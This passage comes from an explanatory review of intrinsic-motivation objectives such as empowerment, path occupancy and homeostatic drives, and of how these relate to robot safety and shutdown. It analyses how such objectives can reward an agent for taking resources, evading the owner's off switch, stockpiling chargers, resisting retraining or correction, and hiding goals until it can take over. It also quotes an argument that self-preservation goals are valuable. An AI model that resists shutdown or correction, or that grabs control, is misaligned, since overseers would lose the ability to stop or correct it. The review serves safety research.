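Suppose the owner of a house with eight rooms has keys to all of them, which gives the owner 3 bits of empowerment. A robot that can enter only four of the rooms has 2 bits. If the robot copies the keys to the other four, it rises to 3 bits and the owner stays at 3. If it instead takes the owner's only keys to those rooms, it still rises to 3 bits, but the owner drops to 2. The robot's score is the same in both cases, so a reward for its empowerment gives it no reason to copy the keys rather than take them. Some researchers have proposed rewarding the robot for the person's empowerment instead, which a later section covers.

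### Calculating it exactly and estimating it

In a small world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. When outcomes are random, researchers can calculate empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences and calculates the average distribution of outcomes. It then gives more probability to the sequences whose outcomes differ most from that average, and repeats both steps until the empowerment estimate stops rising.

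Empowerment is difficult to compute because there are so many possible action sequences. An agent with 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps has about 15 quadrillion. Salge and colleagues, in their experiments without noise, tried only 1,000 random sequences from each state and counted the different places where they ended. This misses outcomes that few sequences lead to. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and a random sequence leads to one of them 91 percent of the time and to each of the others 1 percent of the time. By their formula, 100 samples would find fewer than seven of the ten on average, giving an estimate of about 2.7 bits instead of the true 3.3.

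In large systems, empowerment has to be estimated with learned models. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a set of *skills*, which are policies that each respond to events in their own way, and a classifier to infer from the outcome which skill the agent used. With eight equally likely skills, the estimate is 3 bits if the classifier always identifies the correct skill with certainty, and 2 bits if it always gives the correct skill a probability of one half. The estimate is a *variational lower bound*, meaning that in theory the true empowerment is at least as high. A second policy then learns to reach states where the estimate is high.

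The estimate is too low if the agent has not discovered a skill or if the classifier can't tell two outcomes apart. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has little control, especially over things it has not practised.

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, also point out that without assumptions about the data, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs a number of samples that grows exponentially. They avoid sampling by training a neural network to represent the world so that the final state depends linearly on the actions, with added Gaussian noise. Water-filling, a standard method, then computes the capacity quickly. The computed capacity depends on how much noise the designer assumes, although *C-STEP* (2026) shows that when an agent's actions have exact effects, the amount of added noise does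 not change which states score highest.

Designers also have to choose which observations count toward empowerment. A robot that can turn a dial to any of 1,024 positions has 10 bits of control over the dial, more than it would get from access to every room in the house. Ji and colleagues therefore limited the calculation to selected variables when they trained their agents. In a game that tracks health and hunger, they left both out, because an agent with full control over its health would need to be able to lower it as well as raise it.

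### What empowered agents do

Zhao and colleagues tested empowerment as a safety bonus. Their simulated agent was a ball in a square box, with a thick wall between it and a goal. A narrow tunnel through the wall was the shorter route, and a wider tunnel further to the right was the longer one. The agent had fewer possible futures inside the narrow tunnel, where it often bumped into the sides. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal, plus its five-step empowerment at every step multiplied by a weight, β. As the researchers raised β, the agent took the longer, wider route more often.

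Zhao and colleagues call this the safer route, but nothing in the narrow tunnel could damage the ball. If it hit a wall, the simulation put it back at the nearest surface. The experiment shows that the bonus makes an agent avoid places where it has less control, but not how well those places match the ones where accidents happen. The weight on the bonus also has to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and the discount factor was 0.95, so staying in the open indefinitely was worth about 20 times the bonus for one step. If that bonus were more than about 0.05, the agent would score higher by never reaching the goal.

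Salge and colleagues removed the task altogether and gave agents a world of blocks, inspired by the game Minecraft. An agent could move, pick up one block at a time, place it or destroy it. At each turn it chose the action that led to the state with the highest estimated 15-step empowerment, counting only the places it could reach. The researchers put three kinds of agent into copies of the same small world and let each take 1,000 actions:

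| Agent | What it could do | What it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Step up onto a single block | Dug down, and used the blocks to build staircases |
| Non-climbing | Move only on the level or fall | Stayed where it was |
| Flying | Move up and down freely | Dug out and destroyed the blocks in its way |

The climbing and flying agents each made a world that suited their own bodies better than the other's. Blocks were only obstacles to the flying agent, and its reward depended only on its own future locations, so it lost nothing by destroying blocks. A household robot with the same reward would have no reason to go around a vase if knocking it over were easier.

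The non-climbing agent shows a flaw in the measure. It could dig down but not climb out, so digging would have taken away most of its options. Yet the places below counted towards its empowerment, because it could have reached them. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called *sustainable empowerment*, which counts only states from which the agent could return.

In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. A dead agent could no longer move, so its empowerment was zero. Although it received no penalty for dying, the agent usually avoided the lava, placed a block over the stream and crossed to the other side, typically within 50 turns. It planned only one move ahead, but it built the bridge because each step, from picking up the block to placing it, slightly raised its estimated empowerment.

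But when lava spread across open ground from a corner, the agents at first moved to the middle and carried on as before, because the lava cut off few of the places they could reach. They reacted once it had cut off noticeably more, and in different runs built an island, dug tunnels or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. These agents had an exact model of their world. A robot that was still learning might notice a spreading hazard much later, or misjudge what would stop it.

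Until recently, researchers had mostly seen such behaviour in very small worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues trained agents from scratch in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 17 actions, and measured empowerment over the agent's inventory. Early in training, the agents learned to make and use tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appeared. This choice of variable partly builds in resource gathering, since an agent scored on what it can do with its inventory has to collect things. The shelters are more interesting because the score doesn't include enemies or survival. Shelters help the score indirectly, since an agent that dies can't collect anything.

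### Several agents in one world

When agents share a world, each one's actions can change what the others can do. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the field, describes some situations where one agent can gain only at another's expense, some where selfish agents all end up with high empowerment, and some where their strategies settle into a balance. It also reports simulations in which agents could sense only how many others were in each direction. When evolution favoured the agents with the highest empowerment, they arranged themselves into structures, because each agent could tell more positions apart when the crowd had visible features.

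Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat other agents' actions as noise in the channel between an agent's own actions and its future. They simulated two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, with an elastic cord joining their tips. Each agent maximised its control over its own pendulum's angle. This control is greatest when the pendulum is balanced upright, because a small push can then send it either way.

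When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to reach the upright position and stay there, while the cord held the weaker one down. With motors of similar strength, both pendulums could reach the top together, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other's pendulum reached the upright position even with a motor too weak to get it there alone.

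The same researchers simulated a flock of 125 agents that by default turned to match their neighbours' direction. With this rule alone, the flock soon moved in one direction and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When the agents also maximised their own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where every agent except the leader maximised the leader's empowerment, the followers lined up with each other and the leader moved against them.

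The pendulum experiment is the clearest case in this section of one agent's empowerment coming at another's expense. The stronger agent's objective had no term for holding the other down, so its dominance was a side effect of its strength and of the cord. When choosing an action, it assumed that the other's motor was off. Shah and colleagues used an approximation that treats actions as small pushes, and their agents did not try to predict each other's moves, so the results provide little evidence about agents that could plan to weaken a rival.

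A designer can create such conflict deliberately. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes a computer-game opponent that maximises its own empowerment and minimises the player's. A third term keeps it in places where it can at least affect what the player perceives, so it is likely to have chances to interfere later. Its designers had to add the player's empowerment to the formula as a separately weighted term, and anyone who wanted a machine to protect a person's options would have to do the same.

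### Path occupancy

An empowered agent can earn its reward by standing still in a good place. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues wanted an objective that would keep an agent moving, and proposed the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent tries to fill the space of possible future paths. At each step it earns more the less likely its action was under its own policy, and the less likely the resulting change of state was. From a starting state s, the total it can expect is:

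V(s) = expected sum over t of γᵗ × [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

Here γ is the discount factor, α weights the variety of the agent's actions, and β, which is unrelated to the β in the tunnel experiment, weights the unpredictability of what follows from them. With β at 0, α at 1 and γ at 0.9, a robot that can always choose freely among four moves gets 2 bits now, 1.8 bits from the next step, and so on, for a total of 20 bits.

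In an absorbing state, such as being destroyed, the agent has only one available action and its state never changes, so the total is 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore write that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". Survival is instrumental in their account, because the agent needs it only to keep acting in varied ways.

The best policy chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the value of the future it leads to. When all directions are about equally good, the agent wanders almost at random. When one direction leads to food and the others to starvation, it heads for the food nearly every time.

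The main experiment used a grid of four connected rooms with a food source in a corner of each. Every step cost the agent one unit of energy, and an agent with none left could no longer move. Three agents lived in this world for up to 50,000 steps:

- The occupancy agent, with β at 0, stored up energy and then roamed, entering all four rooms. It visited every location, except when each meal supplied little energy.
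- A reward-seeker, which earned external reward for food, stayed near one food source most of the time and did not usually see the whole area.
- A random walker starved before it got far.

The researchers gave the reward-seeker just enough random moves to survive as long as the occupancy agent. So the comparison shows that the two agents behave differently while alive, but it can't show which objective keeps an agent alive longer.

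In a variation, moves in one room had random results. With β above 0, agents earn reward for this randomness, and those with a low γ, which gives future reward little weight, spent much of their time there. Agents with a higher γ mostly stayed away because they could not reliably reach food from inside the room. How strongly noise attracts an agent therefore depends on β and γ, which the designer sets.

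Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested an agent with a pet. The agent could go to a lever and open or close a fence that restricted only the pet. The pet moved at random, and its location was part of the state. With β at 0, the agent used the lever as another way to vary its actions, so the fence was open about half the time. With β equal to α, it left the fence open nearly all the time, giving up some variety in its own actions. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism.

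That name gives the agent too much credit. The agent opened the fence because a roaming pet makes the future less predictable, and a randomly bouncing ball would have had the same effect. The objective does not measure what the pet can choose or whether freedom is good for it, so a household robot with this reward might let the dog out onto a busy road.

### Where the two objectives part

Empowerment and path occupancy both favour having many options, but they treat unpredictability in opposite ways. The table compares them, in bits per press, for a robot that presses each of four buttons equally often, with α = 1.

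| What the buttons do | Empowerment | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = 1 | Occupancy, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each opens a different door | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each opens one of four doors at random | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| None of them does anything | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A negative β makes the agent prefer predictable results, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note approximates empowerment. As the last row shows, the match is only approximate because occupancy counts pressing a button that does nothing as a varied action, whereas empowerment counts only actions that have an effect.

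The two objectives produced different behaviour in direct comparisons. In the four-room world, an agent maximising five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In a second test, each agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The empowerment agent held the pole upright with small corrections, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side and used much more of the track. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also kept the pole nearly upright, because that was furthest from failure.

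Some of this contrast comes from how the researchers built the empowered agent, which always moved to the accessible state with the highest score. Salge and colleagues used a similar rule but estimated empowerment from random samples, and their agents' behaviour varied much more. Even so, a small area can offer many reachable states, and an agent may have no reason to leave it, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. This makes an empowered robot easier for a supervisor to predict. An occupancy agent is unpredictable by design whenever it has energy to spare, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe its behaviour then as "somewhat risky".

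Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the two objectives have more in common than this suggests. He groups them with *active inference*, a theory in which an agent acts to reduce its uncertainty and bring about the observations it expects or prefers. In his view, all three favour variety within limits: empowerment limits it to outcomes the agent can control, and active inference to outcomes that fit the agent's model of itself and its world. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues concluded that active inference leads to rigid, predictable behaviour, but Kiefer replies that fuller versions of the theory also favour variety in the choice of policies.

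Kiefer's most important objection concerns death. Occupancy agents avoid it in the experiments because the simulation gives a dead agent zero entropy forever. But when a real body falls apart, its parts can end up in far more arrangements than before. If the objective counted all of those arrangements, death "ought to be *attractive*", Kiefer writes, unless the agent already has a built-in distinction between itself and its environment. He concludes that the survival instinct comes partly from how the designer divides the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states.

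This objection is weaker when β is 0, the default in the experiments, because only actions count toward the reward and a destroyed robot takes none. It matters more when β is positive. Suppose the state includes the positions of the people and pets in a house. They keep moving after someone switches the robot off, so the state stays unpredictable. If the designer's formula still counts that movement, the robot loses much less reward by being shut down than it would if the formula treated "off" as a single state in which nothing happens.

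### Protection or appetite for control

The case for empowerment as a safety measure is that an agent with many options can still act when something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues call a state intrinsically safe if the agent can reach many different futures from it. Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty, without knowing where the ball will go. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes using low empowerment as a warning that a robot is about to enter a state it can't recover from. Rifel describes tests with a pendulum and a robot arm, but gives expected results rather than findings.

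A proof by Ji, Levine and colleagues supports part of this case. In worlds with a finite number of states, a state's empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a task it learns about later. The proof assumes that no kind of task is more likely than another. Without that assumption, a highly empowered state may give no ability to adapt, and in continuous worlds even unlimited empowerment can come with almost none. The robot with its 1,024-position dial is in roughly this situation if none of its future tasks involves the dial.

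More fundamentally, the measure protects only the agent's own options. It gives a robot a reason to avoid falling down the cellar stairs, but a reason to avoid breaking a vase or injuring a person only if the harm would reduce what the robot can do.

The same formula also rewards gaining control. Keys, tools and access to more rooms can raise the score, and so can removing interference. Suppose a robot can reliably reach four places, but there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off before it gets to any of them. Its empowerment is then 1 bit instead of 2, because its choice of where to go has no effect half the time. Moving out of the owner's reach would restore the lost bit. This follows from the definition of empowerment, but it was not observed in the experiments above, none of which included an off switch.

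An agent can't keep gaining empowerment indefinitely, because empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, or of the number of outcomes the agent's sensors can distinguish. On an empty floor, a robot with four moves and a one-step horizon already has the maximum of 2 bits, so more keys would add nothing. With a 100-step horizon, the limit from its actions rises to 200 bits, and it may have much more to gain. A short horizon therefore restrains an agent, but it also weakens the protection, as the slow response to the spreading lava showed.

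How designers use the measure matters as much as its definition. An agent that maximises empowerment always prefers more of it. A filter like Rifel's only penalises having too little, so it gives a robot no reason to collect keys once the robot has enough options. But the filter would still treat the off switch as a hazard, because a robot that is switched off has no options, so the designer would have to add an exception.

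## Homeostasis: reward for keeping internal variables in range

In biology, *homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within narrow limits. An agent with a homeostatic objective is rewarded for keeping its own internal variables in range, so once its battery is at the target level, more charge lowers its score. An agent rewarded for empowerment, by contrast, can often gain from acquiring more, such as another key. Some safety researchers hope that an agent whose objective can be fully satisfied will have less reason to take more than it needs.

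### Set points and drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. In their theory, the *internal state* is a list of variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, and each has an ideal value, its *set point* h*. The *drive* is the distance of the whole list from the set points, and an action earns reward by reducing it:

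drive = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

The constants n and m determine the shape of the drive function. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because this reproduces several patterns in animal behaviour.

Suppose the household robot regulates its charge and motor temperature, with set points of 60 percent and 30°C. We measure deviations in units of 10 percentage points for charge and 2°C for temperature, and let n = 4 and m = 2. At 30 percent charge and 30°C, the deviations are 3 and 0, so the drive is √(3⁴) = 9. Charging to 40 percent lowers the drive to √(2⁴) = 4, so the reward is 9 − 4 = 5.

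| Change in charge | Reward with the motor at 30°C | Reward with the motor at 36°C |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 percent | 5 | 2.9 |
| 40 to 50 percent | 3 | 0.8 |
| 50 to 60 percent | 1 | 0.1 |
| 60 to 70 percent | −1 | −0.1 |

Each extra unit of charge earns the robot less reward than the last, and charging beyond the set point earns a negative reward. Charging also earns less when the motor is too hot. At 40 percent charge and a motor temperature of 36°C, the robot would earn 0.8 for charging further but 4.2 for cooling down by 2 degrees, so it earns more by switching to cooling, the more urgent need. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to how hunger suppresses an animal's other motives.

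This competition between needs could be a problem if one of them is there for safety. For example, a designer might add a third variable for the distance the robot keeps from people. Coming one unit too close reduces the reward by 1 point when everything else is at its set point, but by only 0.02 points when the charge is down to 10 percent. The penalty would then do little to keep the robot away from people.

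### Why seeking this reward keeps the agent in range

A simpler design subtracts points at every step for the distance from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin prove that rewarding reductions in drive favours the same behaviour. If D₀ is the drive at the start, and the total deviation is D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ and so on, then:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total deviation

The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering its total deviation. With γ at 0.9, a robot that charges from 30 to 60 percent in three equal steps has a total deviation of 4.9 and receives a total reward of 8.51. If it first lets the charge fall to 20 percent and then gains 20 points in each of the next two steps, its total deviation is 19.6 and its total reward is 7.04.

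The proof compares paths that start from the same internal state and end at the set point, and it requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, both robots would earn 9, and the reward would no longer favour the safer path.

The agent also has to estimate correctly how its actions affect its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus for very tasty food. If our robot received 2 bonus points for every 10 percentage points of charge, it would keep charging to 70 percent and then stop. A small mistake in the reward therefore moves the target but doesn't make the robot charge without limit.

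In the original theory, the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent at its set point could rest forever. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues gave the agent a body that gets tired and whose internal state drifts even when the agent does nothing, so it can rest for a while but must eventually act again. Time in their model is continuous, so discounting depends on how much time passes rather than how many actions the agent takes. They show that the equivalence still holds, and their simulated agent learned to keep itself alive.

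*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), describes how researchers have since extended the method to neural networks that process camera images, and to real robots. It also stresses that these agents plan ahead, which can make their behaviour look odd. A fever, for example, raises body temperature above normal but helps to end an infection. A homeostatic agent may likewise accept a larger deviation now to avoid a longer one later, so a supervisor who sees a robot's charge falling can't assume something has gone wrong.

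### Active inference

Active inference, which Kiefer groups with empowerment and path occupancy, produces similar behaviour without a separate reward signal. The designer gives the agent a probability distribution over observations, in which preferred observations are more probable. A battery reading near 60 percent might have a high probability and a reading of 5 percent a very low one, so the distribution does the work of a set point. As Kiefer explains, the agent favours plans with a low *expected free energy*:

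expected free energy = expected surprisal of the observations − expected information gain

The surprisal here is measured against the agent's preferences, and the information gain is about hidden facts, such as whether a second charger works. Suppose that staying beside the first charger leads to a reading with a preferred probability of one half, so its surprisal is 1 bit, and provides no information. Testing the second charger leads to a less preferred reading, with a surprisal of 2 bits, but provides 1.5 bits of information. Subtracting information from surprisal gives scores of 1 for staying and 0.5 for going, and the robot goes because the lower score is better. Once it has learned whether the second charger works, the trip provides no more information and scores 2, so the robot stays where it is.

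Homeostatic reinforcement learning and active inference are closely related. Keramati and Gutkin point out that if an internal state's preferred probability is proportional to e^(−drive), its surprisal equals the drive plus a constant. But their agent has to learn from rewards which actions reduce its drive, whereas an active-inference agent works out which plans should lead to the observations it prefers.

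The information term is the more important difference for safety. A purely homeostatic agent has no reason to investigate a locked room unless the room might contain something it needs. An active-inference agent may investigate if it is uncertain about what is inside, even when all its readings are ideal. Designers can also add curiosity to a homeostatic agent, as Yoshida and colleagues recommend, to help it find resources. In both cases, the agent can act for reasons other than meeting its needs.

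### Can such an agent have enough?

Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that bounded objectives are safer. An agent that maximises the number of paper clips always benefits from making more, so it may have a reason to take extreme measures. Under a homeostatic objective, an agent trying to raise a variable does worse if it raises it too far. Having several needs restrains the agent further, because a surplus of food does not make up for a lack of water.

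A simulation by Keramati and Gutkin gives this case some support. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and let each take 1,500 steps. None got more than 61 units from it. The agents had no prior knowledge that extreme states were bad, but learned from the small penalties for moving in the wrong direction. But each action changed the internal state by only one unit, and the agents could always turn back, so the simulation doesn't show that a homeostatic robot would avoid the cellar stairs, where a single mistake can cause a fall.

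A more serious gap in the argument is that an agent with enough charge can always become a little more certain of having enough tomorrow. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that the robot's only charger fails, leaving it with a drive of 9 for that day. With γ at 0.99 per day, its expected total deviation from these failures is 0.01 × 9 × 100, or 9. A second charger that fails independently cuts this to 0.09, and a third to 0.0009. The benefit of each extra charger shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If taking the third charger takes almost no effort, the robot will do it, even if someone else needs that charger.

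The shape of the drive makes rare shortages matter even more. Keramati and Gutkin's agents avoid risk because one large deviation is worse than many small ones. In our example, a flat battery gives a drive of 36, and a battery 10 points above its set point gives a drive of 1. Leaving discounting aside, a robot would accept being overcharged by 10 points for up to 36 days to avoid one day with a flat battery. Agents this cautious are less inclined to gamble, but they also have a reason to stockpile.

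In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. They learned to start warming up at the signal, before their temperature fell, and the later drop became smaller. When the signal came without an injection, they overheated. This is evidence that homeostatic agents can learn to act before a shortage. But the simulation had no supplies to hoard and nobody to take them from, so the claim that such agents would stockpile or guard their sources at other people's expense remains a prediction from the mathematics.

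Designers can weaken the incentive by shortening the horizon, so that distant shortages count for less, or by penalizing the robot for acquiring things. They can also use a range of acceptable values rather than a single point, as Pihlakas does. This removes the reason to correct tiny deviations but not the reason to guard against large ones.

The choice of variable also matters, because an objective can be satiable and still require a great deal of power. A set point for owning half the houses in a town would be just as bounded mathematically as one for battery charge, but reaching it would take far more than a charger. The variable need not be physical. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (Kelkar, 2021) proposes treating long-term goals, and even individual thoughts, as variables with target values. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) gives an agent a set point for "stress" and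 has it learn faster when stress is too high.

### Tests of agents with bounded needs

Even a well-chosen bounded objective helps only if the agent learns to follow it. To test whether agents do, Pihlakas built small grid worlds in which they had to meet several needs, avoid harm or share resources. In the basic homeostasis test, an agent lost points for having too little or too much food. Three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each world. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, learned only from the game history in its input.

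| Test | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Two agents sharing one food source | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

GPT-4o mini and the best of the three algorithms collected unlimited food almost perfectly, while the other two algorithms did much worse. When the agents had to stay within a range, all of them did about as badly as random moves. The hand-written rules did well, so the task was possible. These scores come from worlds whose layout changed between episodes. With a fixed layout, the best trained agent still did poorly in the basic homeostasis test, scoring −72.91.

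The scores combine the penalties for deficiency and excess, so they don't show whether the agents were greedy or incompetent. GPT-4o mini did far better than the trained agents on sharing, but it had only one trial per test, which is weak evidence that it would share reliably.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid so that language models wouldn't have to navigate. At each of 100 steps, a model received the current level of each variable and its own past actions and rewards, and replied with an amount to consume. The levels also rose and fell at random. The model could only add to a level, so if it had consumed too much, it had to wait for the level to fall. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, each did ten runs of every test.

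Both models mostly kept a single variable near its target. With two independent variables, they often did well at first but then pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed sensible amounts for about 40 steps before it started overconsuming, and finished with the second variable 227 units above its target of 100. In another run, it kept increasing its consumption and ended nearly 11,000 units above the target.

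Overconsuming lowered the models' scores, so they were not exploiting a loophole in the reward. Near the end of the second run, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units in one step, which earned 325 points but incurred a penalty of more than 100,000 for excess. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier replies or falling back on a habit of maximising, but they did not test these explanations.

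A separate test rewarded the models for building up two totals evenly, with diminishing returns on each. Both models again tended to put everything into one total. A hint in the instructions to balance the two totals prevented some of the failures, but not all.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected examples to illustrate the types of failure and did not report how often each occurred. Both models are much weaker than current ones, and their weights did not change during the runs. The results are therefore weak evidence about how common the problem is today, or about agents that keep training. But they show that an agent can receive a clear penalty for excess at every step and still keep moving away from its target. The failures appeared after long stretches of good behaviour, so a short test could have missed them.

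*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes balancing several objectives as a basic skill for all animals and one of the hardest for AI. Designers usually combine the objectives into a weighted sum, so a large gain on one can cancel out a serious failure on another. The drive formula avoids this mistake because a surplus never earns reward, but the benchmarks suggest that a better formula is not enough.

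### Giving a machine a vulnerable body

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio went further and proposed robots that would have to maintain homeostasis to survive. According to Laurencon and colleagues' summary, these robots would have feelings and emotions that come directly from their internal states. They would learn by interacting with the world and observing the effects on themselves, without being prepared for every situation.

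Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, call a body *vulnerable* if its condition affects its ability to look after itself. Suppose our robot's motors slow down as its charge falls. At 20 percent charge, it takes longer to reach the charger, uses more of its remaining energy on the way, and may not get there. A robot whose motors run at full strength until the battery is empty has less reason to recharge early.

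Yoshida and Man wanted to know whether agents of this kind would help each other. Their first experiment had two agents, and only one of them, the possessor, had access to food. At each step the possessor could eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 percent chance of dropping at every step. If either agent went without food for too long, the episode ended. The researchers compared four versions of the possessor:

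| Could it observe the partner's energy? | Did the partner's drive count towards its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner needed it |

In the last two versions, the possessor's total drive was its own drive plus half of its partner's. If low energy counts as one unit of drive and both agents are low, eating reduces the possessor's total by 1 and passing food reduces it by 0.5, so the possessor has a reason to eat first and help afterwards.

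The results were similar in two larger worlds where agents had to carry food to each other. In one, an agent that ran low on energy could no longer move. A coupled agent fetched food and got its partner moving again. Agents that could see their partner's need but did not share it never learned to help in either world.

Giving a robot a better model of how people feel will not by itself make it help them; its reward must also depend on their state. But Yoshida and Man set the strength of this coupling themselves and gave the possessor direct access to the partner's internal state. They suggest that future agents could infer this state from behaviour, which would introduce errors. The agents' reward also depended only on energy levels, so a robot coupled to a person this way might keep them well fed while ignoring everything else they wanted. A later section covers robots whose drives represent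 human purposes.

The main objection to vulnerable machines is that they have something to defend. If a small shortage makes the next one more likely, a robot has a stronger reason to keep large reserves and to stop people from moving its charger. Some supporters of homeostatic machines see this drive for self-preservation as an advantage. Kelkar writes that the effort to postpone death drives human creativity, industriousness and morality, and doubts that artificial agents could achieve these without a goal of self-preservation.

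Coupling can also lead an agent to defend other agents as well as itself. If two household robots share their drives and their owner unplugs one to save electricity, the other's drive rises too. The same term that gave the possessor a reason to feed its partner would then give the second robot a reason to plug the first back in.

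## Self-preservation, and whether such agents would let themselves be stopped

A homeostatic robot has a reason to protect whatever keeps its variables in range, which often includes the robot itself. But its designer has to decide how to score being switched off, and can make it the best or the worst state the robot could reach. Designers of robots driven by curiosity or empowerment face the same choice.

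### Survival as an end, as a means or by accident

Suppose a robot rolls away when its owner reaches for the off switch. If the designer rewards the robot for every step it keeps running, rolling away directly raises its score. This is *terminal self-preservation*, in which an agent pursues continued operation for its own sake. If the reward is for exploring the house, the robot gains from rolling away only because it can't explore while it is off, which is *instrumental self-preservation*. The designer may instead have programmed the robot to steer away from anything that approaches, even a chair on wheels. This behaviour also keeps the robot running, but the robot isn't pursuing survival, either for its own sake or to achieve another goal.

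These explanations predict different behaviour once the house holds nothing new. A robot that survives only to explore then has no further reason to avoid the switch, but a robot rewarded for staying on has as much reason as before.

Ring and Orseau's *survival agent* is the simplest model of the terminal case. It scores 1 on each step where its program is identical to the one it started with, and 0 on every other step. It maximises its total score over a fixed number of future steps.

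This definition measures the survival of the agent's program rather than of its machine. A software update lowers the score just as destruction does, so the agent has a reason to resist correction as well as shutdown. Learning also changes the agent's weights, so if the designer counts them as part of the program, the agent scores highest by not learning at all.

A survival agent may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that, whenever the agent takes a certain action, deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough that this will happen, it never takes the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

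An agent can preserve itself as a means to its objective, without having a survival instinct. As *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) explains, a rational agent "cannot achieve whatever objective it has been given if it is dead". The curious agents that learned to avoid dying in Atari games are a simple example. Similar reasoning applies to preserving the objective. Hibbard proves that, under standard assumptions, an agent able to rewrite its own utility function will choose not to. An agent that judges a change by its current objective may also have reason to stop people from retraining it.

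Developers often speed up learning by adding small rewards for steps toward a goal, which can accidentally turn a means into an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how badly this can go in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, and we can adapt their example to the household robot. Suppose the robot must charge before it can clean, and earns 100 points each time it cleans the whole house, about once every 100 steps. Cleaning then earns about 1 point per step. If the designer also gives it 5 points for every step on the charger, it scores about five times as much by staying there forever. A bonus for staying switched on could have the same effect.

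These causes are hard to tell apart by watching an agent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that shutdown tests on language models can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the test scenario triggers. *SurvAIval* (2026) classifies such cases by what the agent does, from openly arguing against shutdown to cancelling it, and by how far it goes towards preventing shutdown.

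Some people may deliberately give agents a survival goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that these could include people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, but also well-intentioned people who want to interact with something more human-like. Man and Damasio's proposal for robots that must maintain homeostasis to survive is arguably close to the second case.

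Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a strong survival goal would have to avoid being turned off. To make this less likely, it might try to stop depending on people and then prevent them from ever disabling it. If it were weaker than people, it would have a reason to hide its goal, and any deal with it would probably last only until it was strong enough to take over.

This argument concerns agents far more capable than a household robot, and its strength depends on how much an agent gains from a slightly lower risk of being stopped. Suppose a survival agent has already cut that risk to 1 in 1,000 per step. Removing the rest of the risk raises its expected score from 9.9 to 10 if γ is 0.9, but from 500 to 1,000 if γ is 0.999. A far-sighted survival agent therefore has a much stronger reason to take extreme measures than a short-sighted one.

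### How an ideal agent values its own death

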